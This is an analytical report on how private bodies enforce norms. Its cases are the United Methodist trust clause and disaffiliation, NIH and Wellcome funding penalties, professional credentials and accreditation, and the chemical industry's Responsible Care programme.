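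### The United Methodist trust clause

The trust clause on local buildings gives the United Methodist Church a stronger hold on its congregations. Until 2019 a departing congregation generally needed the agreement of its annual conference, the regional body that oversees it, to keep its building. That year the General Conference, the denomination's legislature, allowed congregations that disagreed with the denomination over homosexuality to leave with their property until the end of 2023.

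To leave the United Methodist Church with its property, a congregation needed the votes of two-thirds of the professing members present, and then a simple majority at its annual conference. It had to repay any loans from the conference and cover the legal costs, according to UM News' *Exiting congregations face hefty price tag*. It also owed any unpaid apportionments, the yearly sums that conferences ask of their churches, for the previous 12 months, a further 12 months of apportionments, and its share of the conference's unfunded pension obligations. The rule's wording, given in the United Methodist Church of Greater New Jersey's *Paragraph 2553 of the Book of Discipline*, also let conferences add their own terms. Once the congregation had paid, the conference released its claims under the trust clause, as the United Methodist Church's *Book of Discipline* required.

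Wesley Memorial's *What is the financial cost of disaffiliation?* lists one western North Carolina church's apportionments as $182,650 for 2022 and $169,333 for 2023, a total of about $352,000 before adding the pension share.

About a quarter of the denomination's US churches, 7,631 of 30,541, left on these terms, according to the Lewis Center for Church Leadership's *Disaffiliating United Methodist Churches, 2019-2023* (2024). The Lewis Center notes that similar denominations, such as the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America, lost under 10 per cent in recent disputes.

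### Did the clause hold churches or price their departure?

The timing suggests that the clause had kept some churches from leaving earlier. PBS's *A quarter of United Methodist churches in U.S. have left during split* (2023) reports an unofficial tally in which 5,641 of the 7,658 churches with permission to leave had received it in 2023, the last year of the window. Churches that could leave with their buildings at any time would have had less reason to hurry.

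Once the price of leaving was fixed, most churches that wanted to pay it could. In Michigan, 60 churches applied to leave in June 2023 and 58 completed the process, according to the Michigan Annual Conference (2024). Some congregations got a bargain. The Lewis Center quotes a lay member who asked, "Where can you get $1.5 million in property for $25,000?" The standard terms were based on apportionments and pensions, not on the land's value, so small congregations on valuable land got the best deal. Leaving also ended the apportionments, so a church that paid even two full years of them to leave could recover that money within two years, though recovering the pension share might take longer.

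Property was one of several motives. The Lewis Center's list of motives comes from people involved in congregations' discussions, not from a survey, so it doesn't show how common each one was. The Center also estimates that only about half of the departing churches joined another denomination, which is consistent with a wish for independence as well as a dispute over doctrine.

Some churches that wanted to leave could not do so on time. The North Georgia conference paused the process, and Christianity Today described churches whose members wanted to leave and could not. The magazine also reported that some conferences resisted churches that had voted to leave. Yet 41 per cent of North Georgia's churches had left by the end of 2023, so the pause there mostly delayed departures. A few churches elsewhere won approval but did not meet their financial or legal obligations by the deadline, according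 to UM News' *Tracking the official disaffiliation data*.

Differences between neighbouring conferences are harder to explain. West Virginia lost 23 of its 1,039 churches, or 2 per cent, while Western Pennsylvania lost 38 per cent and Kentucky 49 per cent. West Virginia is a conservative state, so it seems unlikely that nearly all its congregations agreed with the liberal side. The Lewis Center asks whether conference policies explain why some places had few departures, but has no answer. If they do, the clause still kept many churches from leaving, and the national figure of 25 per cent understates how many wanted to go.

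The trust clause gave the denomination power over congregations that wanted to leave, but it did nothing to make dissenters who were happy to stay follow the disputed rule. According to Christianity Today, the denomination still officially barred same-sex weddings and non-celibate gay clergy, but had not enforced these bans when bishops and churches disregarded them. Conservatives who agreed with the official rule were the ones who paid to leave.

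In 2024 a General Conference committee voted 62 to 12 to delete the exit rule, according to the United Methodist Church's *Part 5*, and the full conference removed it.

### Grants and genetic engineering

Scientists choose whether to apply for research funding and accept the funder's rules when they take it, much as people do when they join an association, although funders are not associations and some are government agencies. Funders' records provide some of the best evidence on what happens when an organization that provides money enforces a norm.

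In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, genetic material joined together in the laboratory. Some scientists feared that the experiments could create dangerous organisms. The guidelines covered research that NIH paid for and any other recombinant DNA research at institutions that took NIH support, but they were not a general law.

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), tested how far those rules reached. In 1979 he asked a UCLA committee for permission to try gene therapy on patients with inherited blood disorders. The committee had not decided by July 1980, when he treated one patient in Israel and another in Italy. He had told the Israeli hospital that he would not use recombinant DNA, but then used it. The UCLA committee rejected his proposal that month.

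NIH heard about Cline's experiment through rumours among blood researchers, and the *Los Angeles Times* broke the story in October 1980, according to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*. In May 1981, a special NIH committee found that Cline had broken both the DNA guidelines and the federal rules protecting human subjects. NIH then withheld $162,283 in continued funding for one grant, required him to get its approval for future work on humans or with recombinant DNA, and sent the committee's report to the reviewers of his later applications. He also resigned as head of his department.

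Cline appealed, and the federal Departmental Appeals Board upheld the penalty in *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340 (1982)*. The grant he lost was for work on mice and involved no patients. He had used NIH support for the early stages and paid for the human experiments with non-federal money that UCLA administered. Paying for one experiment another way could not protect him, because the rules covered his institution as well as his grants, and NIH could refuse him money for anything.

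This made the threat large, but it did not deter him. In the deterrence formula, his gain *g* was very large because he stood to become the first person to carry out gene therapy, and the chance of punishment *p* may have looked small to him because the experiments were abroad, where he might have expected them to go unnoticed.

Withholding money can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Charles Thomas, a Harvard scientist, was accused of starting DNA experiments without the right paperwork. His grants for that work were on hold for five months before investigators concluded that his laboratory had followed the guidelines.

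The rules did not legally bind laboratories that took no NIH money and worked outside funded institutions. Cook-Deegan found that privately funded researchers followed them anyway. Many thought the hazards were real, and scientists knew that a scandal could damage public trust while Congress was considering bills to regulate the field. Much of the compliance beyond the reach of the grants therefore came from belief in the rules and fear of worse ones.

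Federal rules required an ethics board to review research on in vitro fertilisation before the government could pay for it, and the board ceased to exist in 1980. Private centres carried on the work with money from patients' fees and donations. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the lack of federal funding had removed the government's most direct means of preventing unacceptable practices. A funder that refuses to pay for any work of a given kind loses the chance to set terms for how others do it.

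### Open access before and after enforcement

In 2005 NIH asked the researchers it funded to make their papers open access by putting them in PubMed Central, its free online archive. A year later only 4 per cent were complying (Parthasarathy 2006, *Instituting Change*). In 2008 the request became a legal requirement and a condition of every grant.

Many researchers still ignored the public access policy, and in November 2012 NIH announced a penalty in *Upcoming Changes to Public Access Policy Reporting Requirements* (2012). A researcher whose yearly progress report listed a paper that broke the policy would get an automatic email, and NIH would withhold the next year's money until the researcher showed that the paper complied or gave a satisfactory explanation. The penalty took effect in July 2013. The University of Maryland's *NIH Public Access Compliance* relays the agency's statement that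 noncompliance had delayed about 20 per cent of continuing awards.

The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, went further in 2012, when 45 per cent of the papers it funded were still breaking its open-access rule more than five years after the rule began. Chemistry World's *UK charitable foundation will cut the grants of scientists* reported that the trust would withhold the final payment on a grant, ignore papers that were not open access when judging an applicant's record, and give no new grants to researchers in breach.

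Compliance with open-access policies rose at both funders. Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don't comply with open-access policy* (2014) reports a rise from 55 to 69 per cent at Wellcome between March 2012 and April 2014, after Wellcome had withheld 63 payments, and from 75 to 82 per cent at NIH. Price's *NIH Sees Surge in Open-Access Manuscripts* (2013) reports that scientists approved more than 10,000 manuscripts for the NIH archive in May 2013, against a monthly average of 5,100 in 2011–12. Part of that surge was probably a backlog, but the monthly average for 2014 was still 7,057, about 37 per cent above the 2012 figure, according to *Public Funding and Open Access to Research*.

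These comparisons have no control group, and NIH improved its tracking tools at about the same time, so enforcement may not explain all of the improvement. *Funders' open access mandates* (Céspedes, Hare and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of 12 funders that also found higher compliance where monitoring had financial consequences. Compliance was also higher among funders with a dedicated archive, a ban on embargoes or a larger share of health research, so the effect of the financial consequences is hard to isolate.

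A delayed payment worked here even though the loss of a grant had not deterred Cline. A mild and reversible penalty is enough when breaking the rule brings little gain and detection is almost certain. Depositing a paper takes little effort, so researchers gained almost nothing by not doing so, and NIH could check nearly every paper they reported.

The threat of delayed funding works less well when the funder's yearly check cannot enforce what the rule demands. For papers accepted from July 2025, NIH requires free access on the day of publication. Wang (2026), in *Ending the NIH embargo accelerated public access to funded research*, compared 1,880 NIH-funded papers from early 2026 with matched papers from the same journals, and with papers from a year earlier. Four months after publication, availability had risen 19.4 percentage points more for the NIH-funded papers, but only 0.1 per cent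 of them were available on the day of publication. Researchers typically submitted their manuscripts for free access 72 days after acceptance, while journals published the papers after nine. Wang did not test enforcement, but he notes that NIH sets its deadline to the day and ties the check that can delay funding to an annual report.

Some rules are also easy to satisfy on paper. Many funders and journals ask scientists to share their data. Samuel and Mietchen (2026), in *How did data sharing evolve in the decade since the FAIR Principles?*, found that the share of biomedical articles with a data availability statement rose from about 2 per cent in 2011 to 68 per cent in 2025, in a sample of 6.8 million. By 2025, however, more than 19 per cent of articles merely offered data on request. In two earlier tests that they cite, researchers emailed requests for such data; fewer than two in five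 were met in one test and fewer than one in five in the other. A funder that checks only for a statement therefore cannot be sure that scientists will share their data.

### Bodies that live on dues

Most trade associations have no grants to withhold. Their members pay dues, often in proportion to size, so the association depends most on its largest members, which are also the hardest to discipline.

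Suppose an association has an annual budget of $10 million, with one member paying $4 million and 20 others paying $300,000 each. Expelling a small member costs the association 3 per cent of its budget. Expelling the large one costs 40 per cent, and the staff who investigated it may lose their jobs. If the association values the credibility it gains from expelling an offender at $1 million a year, it will expel any small member that offends but never the large one. The large member may also benefit from this leverage without breaking a rule, by paying late, or threatening to, while the association is still writing the rules.

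In 2017, after public anger over drug prices, PhRMA, the main trade association of US drug companies, set a minimum for its members' research spending. Twenty-two companies lost their membership as a result. The largest firms easily met the minimum, so the association could tighten its standards without losing the members that paid most.

A federation with many members depends less on any one of them. The Southern Baptist Convention has tens of thousands of churches and could have survived without Prestonwood's million. But a large federation is still vulnerable if many members leave together, as the United Methodists found. Their Northwest Texas conference lost 81 per cent of its churches and planned to merge with two others in the state.

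Equal dues would remove the difference between large and small members but limit the budget to what the smallest could afford. An endowment would make the centre less dependent on each year's payments, but the most likely donors are the largest members. FINRA avoids most of the problem because a broker that stops paying its fees cannot simply leave and keep trading with the public.

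## Credentials, certificates and accreditation

An association with no grants to withhold may still control a credential that its members need. A credential is a mark that shows outsiders that the holder meets a standard, and the body that issues it can withdraw it. The usual way to earn one is certification, in which a body checks a person, product or organisation against a written standard and issues a certificate. A licence is permission under state law to do something that would otherwise be illegal. Accreditation is a formal finding that an organisation is competent to do its work, and it can apply to colleges, hospitals, laboratories or firms that audit AI systems.

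Someone who loses a credential loses only what outsiders gave in return for it, such as a job, customers or government money. Those benefits make up most of *b*, the yearly value of membership in the deterrence formula. A credential should therefore discipline its holder only to the extent that other people insist on it.

### What a US doctor can lose

Several bodies can discipline a US doctor, and each can withdraw only what it granted.

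| What the doctor loses | Who decides | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of a medical society, such as the American Medical Association | The society, usually through an ethics council | The doctor loses a vote and member services |
| Specialty board certificate | A private board, such as the American Board of Internal Medicine | The doctor may lose jobs or insurance contracts that require it |
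| Hospital privileges | The hospital's governing board, on its medical staff's advice | The doctor cannot treat patients at that hospital |
| State licence | The state's medical board, a public agency | The doctor cannot practise in that state |

People often confuse board certificates with medical licences. A doctor may practise without a certificate but not without a licence. When the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) revoked two doctors' certificates in August 2024, Medical Brief wrongly headlined its report *US doctors lose licences over Covid misinformation*, although the article correctly described the loss of board certification.

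One body's decision can influence another's. A hospital that restricts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days over competence or conduct must report it to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that other hospitals must check before granting the doctor privileges.

Despite its name, the Southern Baptist Credentials Committee is not a credentialing body in this sense, because a church that passes its review gets no mark that employers or customers look for.

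### The Royal Society and Elon Musk

The Royal Society, founded in 1660, is the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences. Its fellowship is an honour, and nobody needs it to do research. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, became a fellow in 2018. The disciplinary regulations in the society's *Code of Conduct* allow it to act against fellows who fall short in "professional or relevant personal conduct", to protect its reputation. Its governing Council makes the final decision after the fellow has had a chance to respond.

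By March 2025 two fellows had resigned over Elon Musk's membership of the Royal Society, and more than 3,400 scientists and academics had signed an open letter protesting at the society's inaction. According to Times Higher Education's *Elon Musk survives Royal Society expulsion bid*, the critics' complaints included his part in cutting US research funding and his attack on the Labour MP Jess Phillips as a "rape genocide apologist". More than 150 fellows met on 3 March. They agreed to combat misinformation and "ideologically motivated attacks" on science (Fortune, 2025) but reached no decision on Musk. An earlier Fortune article (2025) noted that the society had expelled nobody in more than 150 years.

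Later that month the society decided against disciplinary action. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society condemned over inaction on Elon Musk fellowship* (2025) reported fears that expulsion "could do more harm than good" for science and the academy. In September, Musk told an anti-immigration rally in London that "you either fight back or you die". The Council discussed the speech and again took no action on his fellowship. The president said it was not the society's role to police fellows' personal political opinions, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society will not expel Musk over anti-immigration comments* (2025).

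Supporters of the decision also argue that the fellowship rewards work already done. Michele Dougherty, the Astronomer Royal, told LBC that Musk had earned it through his work on launches and spacecraft. Stephen Curry, the biologist who wrote the open letter, disagreed. In *Critique of comments by the President of the Royal Society* (Occam's Typewriter, 2026), he wrote that in June 2025 he had suggested three steps to repair the society's standing, and that it had since partly taken one of them.

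The central question is whether a fellowship recognises only past achievement or also vouches for conduct. The code's wording supports the critics because it covers personal conduct, but it lets the Council judge which conduct is relevant.

Expulsion would hardly have deterred Musk. When the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for it, Musk replied on X that only "craven, insecure fools" cared about awards and memberships. His customers and investors do not ask whether he is a fellow. The two sides argued mainly about the society's own reputation, which could suffer if it kept him or if it seemed to punish political speech.

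### Societies that do not control the right to work

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, treats violations of its ethics code as inconsistent with membership. Expulsion means little to most programmers, because they can find work without joining. But the ACM also runs leading journals and conferences, and it can bar authors from them for offences such as plagiarism, whether or not they are members. An academic whose career depends on publishing there may fear that ban far more than losing membership.

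The American Psychological Association has no power over a psychologist's licence, which comes from a state board. In 1983 it dropped Paul Cameron, a psychologist known for hostile claims about gay people, after he refused to cooperate with an ethics inquiry. He had tried to resign, but the association did not let members resign during an investigation. He carried on publishing through an institute he had founded, but his critics have cited his removal ever since as a reason to distrust his work. When a society like this removes a member, publishing the finding can matter more than the loss of membership.

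### Certificates that employers ask for

Many US hospitals and insurers expect doctors to hold a specialty certificate, so a private board can damage a career more than most societies can. In 2024 the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) revoked the certificates of Paul Marik and Pierre Kory, who had founded a group that promoted the drug ivermectin for COVID-19. The Hospitalist reported that Kory lost certificates in internal medicine, pulmonary disease and critical care, and that Marik lost two. The board later revoked the certificates of Peter McCullough, a cardiologist who had also made disputed claims about COVID-19, according to Vision Monday's *ABIM Revokes Certification of Another Doctor Who Made Controversial COVID Claims*.

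The ABIM first notified Marik and Kory of possible discipline in May 2022, more than two years before it acted. *American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) Punishes Doctors* (2024), from their group, the FLCCC Alliance, called the revocations a dangerous shift away from scientific debate. The board does not comment publicly on its reasons, which makes that charge harder to answer. On the other side, *Better late than never, the ABIM finally revokes two board certifications* (2024), from the surgeon's blog Respectful Insolence, asked why the board had taken so long.

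By then the penalty had probably lost much of its force. Marik had left his medical school post at the end of 2021, and Kory was treating patients in private practice. A certificate matters most to a doctor who needs a hospital job, and much less to one whose patients come for the views the board objects to. Discipline may even help such a doctor. Science-Based Medicine, a blog critical of both men, argued that doctors like them benefit from portraying themselves as victims.

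The CFA Institute grants the Chartered Financial Analyst mark, which many investment firms look for when hiring. The institute's *Disciplinary sanctions* lists penalties ranging from a private letter to permanent loss of the mark. Its *Rules of Procedure* (2017) let people who dispute a hearing panel's decision take it to an appeal panel. The institute also searches for people using the mark without permission.

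The institute posts the names of people it has publicly sanctioned since 2000, but the list can't be used to count sanctions per year. The institute removes censures and resignations after a year and most suspensions once they end, and it leaves out private reprimands and exam cheating cases.

The CFA Institute had 213,700 members in fiscal 2025, and about 85 per cent of its $416 million in revenue came from credentialing and certificate programmes, according to its *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It can discipline any member because losing one costs it almost nothing, while a scandal that made employers doubt its credentials could cost it a great deal. A trade association that depends on a few large firms could lose much of its revenue by expelling one of them.

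### From complaint to published outcome at FP Canada

FP Canada, a non-profit, certifies Canada's financial planners. It grants the Certified Financial Planner (CFP) mark and a second certificate for associate planners. FP Canada's *Enforcement Process* sets out how its Standards Council deals with misconduct.

Members of the public and other regulators can complain, and the council also opens cases itself after reading news reports, regulators' notices or planners' annual declarations. Staff check whether the person held a certificate at the time, how much risk the public faces and whether the complaint can be substantiated. If staff reasonably suspect a breach, the council's executive director can order an investigation, and the planner gets a chance to respond.

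A Conduct Review Panel of planners and members of the public then decides whether to dismiss the case, with or without a letter of guidance, or send it to a hearing. Three people, at least two of them CFP planners, hear the case, and the accused planner may submit evidence and bring a lawyer. If the three find misconduct, they can admonish the planner, order remedial steps, suspend or revoke the certificate, ban the planner from getting it back, and charge the planner for the costs of the case.

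FP Canada publishes all hearing and appeal decisions and links planners' disciplinary records to the online tool that customers use to find a planner. A planner who ignores an investigation can lose the certificate for that alone. In exceptional cases, the council can have a planner suspended before the hearing.

Investment Executive reported the council's figures for 2024, and Advisor.ca's *Complaints, permanent bans up for financial planners in 2025* (2026) reported those for 2025.

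| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 87 | 128 |
| Opened by the council itself | 52 | 69 |
| From the public | 22 | 53 |
| Sent to the Conduct Review Panel | 22 | 27 |
| Sent to a hearing panel | 9 | 8 |
| Hearings held | 12 | 15 |
| Hearing outcomes that were permanent bans or revocations | 38% | 42% |
| Hearing outcomes that were suspensions or temporary bans | 50% | 25% |

Only one complaint in sixteen went to a hearing panel in 2025, but the planner lost the certificate, temporarily or permanently, in two-thirds of hearing outcomes. Most review panel cases ended with a letter of guidance. Canada had 17,446 CFP planners that year, according to *Progress and Performance* (2026), the annual report of FPSB, the international body that oversees the CFP mark, so there was roughly one complaint per 136 planners.

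FP Canada is more willing than the Royal Society to punish members for what they say outside work. Its council brought a case against a planner over LinkedIn posts that it considered demeaning and discriminatory, and in 2025 a case involving social media posts ended in a permanent ban. Planners ask clients to trust them with their money, so the council has a stronger reason than the Royal Society to treat character as part of its standard.

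CFP Board, the separate body that certifies 107,529 planners in the United States, has a similar process. Its *Procedural Rules* apply to anyone who has signed its certification and trademark agreement. The "trademark license" in that agreement is a private permission to use the CFP mark, so a planner who loses it can still give financial advice if securities regulators allow it.

CFP Board often relies on government agencies to uncover misconduct. It suspended one planner after the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, found that he had steered profitable trades to himself and others and unprofitable ones to clients (CFP Board, 2025). When it investigates for itself, it can penalize a planner just for not answering questions, as it did in a case about a federal tax lien (CFP Board, 2026). Planners can appeal, and one appeal found a suspension too long (CFP Board,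 2025). Some planners have gone to arbitration, and CFP Board's *Notice of Arbitration Decisions* (2025) records three cases that the board won.

Public sanctions are rare there too. CFP Board announced 17 actions in its January 2025 notice, 11 in July, 13 in October and 11 in November. Those 52 actions amount to about one for every 2,000 planners.

Ontario has moved the Canadian credential closer to a licence. Since 2022, provincial law has reserved the title "financial planner" for people with a credential from an approved body. A planner who loses their only approved credential must stop using the title, but not necessarily stop giving advice. However, the *2024 Credentialing Body Annual Information Return (AIR) Report* from FSRA, the province's financial regulator, counts five approved bodies. A planner banned by FP Canada can therefore keep the title if they already hold a credential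 from another approved body, which raises *s*, the share of the benefit still available outside.

### When accreditation opens public money

US students can use federal aid only at a college that a recognised accreditor has approved. The accreditors are private bodies. The GAO, the agency that audits federal programmes for Congress, says the aid was worth more than $136 billion in fiscal 2013. According to the Center for American Progress (2016), a liberal think tank, a college needs approval from an accreditor of whole institutions to qualify, and approval of a single programme is usually not enough.

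The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) accredited many for-profit colleges. In 2016 the Education Department moved to end its power to make colleges eligible for federal aid, after evidence that the colleges it accredited had very poor results. AlterNet (2016) reported that the colleges would have 18 months to find another accreditor. ITT Technical Institute, one of those colleges, received nearly $800 million in federal aid in 2013. In August 2016 the department barred ITT from enrolling new students with federal aid, citing ACICS's own finding that the company was out of compliance, and ITT closed within weeks. ACICS regained its recognition in 2018 and lost it for good in 2022.

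A hospital can qualify for Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, through either approval by a private accreditor such as the Joint Commission or inspection by a state agency, so a hospital that loses its accreditation can more easily stay open. A public hospital in Los Angeles, later called King-Harbor, lost its Joint Commission accreditation in 2005 and stayed open. In August 2007 it failed a federal inspection, lost about $200 million a year in federal money and closed its emergency room the same day.

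It is also unclear whether private accreditation makes hospitals much safer. In *Association between Patient Outcomes and Accreditation in US Hospitals* (2018), Miranda Lam and colleagues compared more than 3,000 accredited hospitals with about 1,000 that state agencies inspected. Death rates within 30 days were 10.2 per cent at the accredited hospitals and 10.6 per cent at the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the study compared two kinds of oversight, it provides little evidence about how hospitals would perform with neither.

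### Why accreditors rarely withdraw approval

Between October 2009 and March 2014, accreditors issued at least 984 sanctions to 621 US schools and ended the accreditation of 66, according to the GAO. In 2012 they cited financial problems more often than academic ones. Even colleges on probation usually keep their accreditation. The Center for American Progress (2018) found that, among colleges on probation between 2010 and 2015 whose outcome was known, national accreditors withdrew approval from 34 of 188, or 18 per cent, and regional accreditors from 7 of 99, or 7 per cent. ACICS withdrew approval from 4 of 72.

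Part of the reason is that the penalty is so severe. The GAO reported that accreditors may hesitate to act because a college would lose its students' federal aid. Students who have done nothing wrong would then have to find somewhere else to study.

A rare penalty can still deter if it is large enough. Suppose accreditation is worth $10 million a year to a college that has no other way to get aid. With the earlier discount factor of 0.9, losing it would cost the college $100 million. A 7 per cent chance of withdrawal is an expected loss of $7 million, so it would be worth spending up to that much on repairs that remove the risk. If the college could keep 80 per cent of the value by moving to another accreditor, the expected loss would fall to $1.4 million.

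Colleges can now change accreditors more easily. Ithaka S+R's *Improving Oversight in Higher Ed* (2026) notes that the regional boundaries between accreditors ended in 2020. Florida went further in 2022 and required its public colleges to change accreditors periodically. An accreditor that could lose colleges this way has less freedom to be strict.

Researchers disagree about whether accreditors punish the right colleges. The GAO found that colleges with weaker student outcomes were on average no more likely to face sanctions than others. *Bobbing for Bad Apples* (2018), a working paper from Stanford, found that sanctioned colleges did, on average, perform poorly on the kinds of measures reformers want to use. The findings may differ because the studies used different measures and methods. Neither study shows that sanctions caused colleges to improve. Showing that would require also following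 similar colleges that were not sanctioned.

### Do professions protect their own?

Critics of private discipline say members of a profession go easy on one another. ACICS is a strong example, because two-thirds of the commissioners who decided on accreditation were executives at for-profit colleges, according to Truthout's *Education Department Terminates Agency That Allowed Predatory For-Profit Colleges to Thrive*. The American Psychological Association hired a lawyer, David Hoffman, to examine its dealings with the US military over the interrogation of detainees. He concluded in 2015 that it had mishandled ethics complaints against prominent national security psychologists in order to protect them.

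The usual reply is that outsiders may not recognise bad work. Experts told the GAO that academic reviewers have the knowledge to judge a college's quality and can tell it how to improve. FP Canada includes members of the public on its panels, which partly addresses bias, but planners still hold at least two of the three seats at a hearing. Publishing decisions probably helps more, because anyone can then compare the penalty with the conduct. FP Canada also opened more than half of its 2025 cases itself, which would be unexpected if it wanted to ignore misconduct.

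The low number of sanctions could mean that few planners break the rules or that the bodies miss most of those who do. Telling these apart would require independent checks on a random sample of members, including people nobody had complained about.

### Do credentials restrict competition?

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman argued that medical licensing let doctors limit their own numbers and so raise their incomes. He thought certification did less harm, because customers could still choose someone without a certificate. Wage data fit this view. In *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (2013), Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found that US workers who needed a government licence earned about 18 per cent more than comparable workers. The difference was much smaller for government certification.

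The gap narrows once employers, hospitals or large buyers insist on a private certificate, because a worker or firm without one may then have few customers. Defenders reply that someone has to screen out incompetent practitioners, and that patients and investors often cannot.

A rival credential would ease the restriction, but it would also weaken discipline because sanctioned members could switch to it. In 2015 doctors unhappy with the cost of keeping up their specialty certificates founded the National Board of Physicians and Surgeons, and some hospitals accept its certificate. Competition can lower the price of a certificate without making it less reliable, but only if the rivals do not compete by being lenient. Ontario tries to prevent that by supervising the rivals. Its regulator, FSRA, approves each credentialing body, collects yearly data on complaints and discipline, and says it has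 pressed the bodies to improve how they report that information and follow up on problems.

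## Inspection and peer pressure in trade associations

A credential or a threat of expulsion does little if nobody checks how members behave. Inspection raises *p*, the chance that an association catches and punishes a member that breaks its rules. Two US industries took very different approaches to inspection after disasters. Under Responsible Care, the code that chemical companies adopted after Bhopal, members mostly graded themselves for 15 years. Electric utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO sends about 20 people into every nuclear plant every two years. An insurer and a federal regulator also act on its findings, and the chemical association had no equivalent.

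### What chemical companies signed

Canadian chemical makers launched Responsible Care in 1985. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in October 1989, when the industry needed to repair its reputation. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990.

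Every member had to adopt the programme's ten guiding principles, such as promptly reporting chemical hazards to officials and the public, and its six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, relations with neighbours, and the conduct of suppliers and customers. Firms had to set up procedures but did not have to reach any particular result. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices.

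Each year the company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. The association's policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the code, but it never expelled one. In 1998 a member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Executives of member firms sat on the board, and antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors may agree to impose on one another.

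The association gradually put more pressure on its weakest members. At first only an outside consultant knew how each company had scored. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, from 1996 the board gave the names of lagging firms to one of its committees, whose members and staff urged those firms to do more. Some firms reportedly resigned. In June 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on some aspects of their performance and send the ranking to the whole membership. This would shame the lowest-ranked firms in front of their competitors, but not their customers or neighbours.

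Companies could also ask for a review by a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. About half had done so by July 2000. The reviewers checked that a company had, say, a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could read it.

The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members buy chemicals from manufacturers and resell them, was stricter. From 1998 it required an on-site audit by an outside firm, and it ended the membership of nine companies that refused. Members had a commercial reason to accept the audit, because their suppliers were already auditing them, each in its own way, and one common inspection was less trouble than many.

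### Who joined, and whether they improved

King and Lenox tested the programme with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which US factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The association had 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

The study weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of phosgene, once a chemical weapon, does far more harm than a pound of food colouring. It based the weights on the size of spill that triggers emergency reporting. A chemical with a limit of one pound counted 5,000 times as much as isopropyl alcohol, which has a limit of 5,000 pounds. The study then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry and each year. A plant's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions, and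 a firm's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size.

Like the large chemical specialists and heavier polluters mentioned earlier, firms with familiar names were more likely to be members. King and Lenox measured familiarity by asking business students which companies or brands they recognised. They found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left.

King and Lenox first pooled all the firms and compared members' improvement with that of non-members of similar size and type. Members improved more slowly, by 0.045 points a year on the relative emissions score. The gap was statistically significant but small, about a ninth of a standard deviation of the yearly changes. King and Lenox then looked only at how a firm's own record changed when it joined or left, which removes any lasting differences between firms. The gap was no longer significant, partly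 because few firms had joined or left, so the evidence that members improved more slowly is weak.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that outside critics may have turned their attention to non-members. They also say members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

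### Plants that joined for someone else's reasons

A firm may join Responsible Care because it expects to have trouble cutting its pollution, in which case its slow progress would be weak evidence about whether the programme works. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for things that push a firm to join but do not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. For example, if local regulators press Dow over a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join. If it does, its Louisiana plant joins too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The study compares plants like the Louisiana one with otherwise similar plants outside the programme.

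The 2013 version covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants owned by non-members, or by 15.1 per cent when pollution is measured relative to plant size. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so membership set a plant back roughly four years.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. In an earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, members did no better than non-members on average, and a rise of 7 to 9 per cent appeared only in some versions of the calculation. The method also assumes that a cleaner process developed in New Jersey does not spread to Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested that assumption statistically, but such tests cannot prove it.

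Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found the opposite for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, which applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, as defined in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. Membership cut these accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69 per cent. When they instead paired each member's plant with similar non-member plants, the reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants, about 15 per cent on the same baseline. Even on the smaller figure, the accidents avoided would have cost $180 million a year.

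One explanation for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, stops production and brings lawsuits, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A firm therefore gains from following good advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks. In the deterrence formula, the gain from breaking a rule, *g*, is small or negative for accident prevention and larger for pollution control, so the lack of inspection mattered more for pollution.

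### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the association announced that every member would have to be certified by independent auditors. The system began in 2005, and all members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007 and renew them every three years. The auditors visit each company's headquarters and some of its plants. They check that it has a management system for setting safety and environmental goals and tracking progress towards them, but they do not require it to meet any particular level of emissions.

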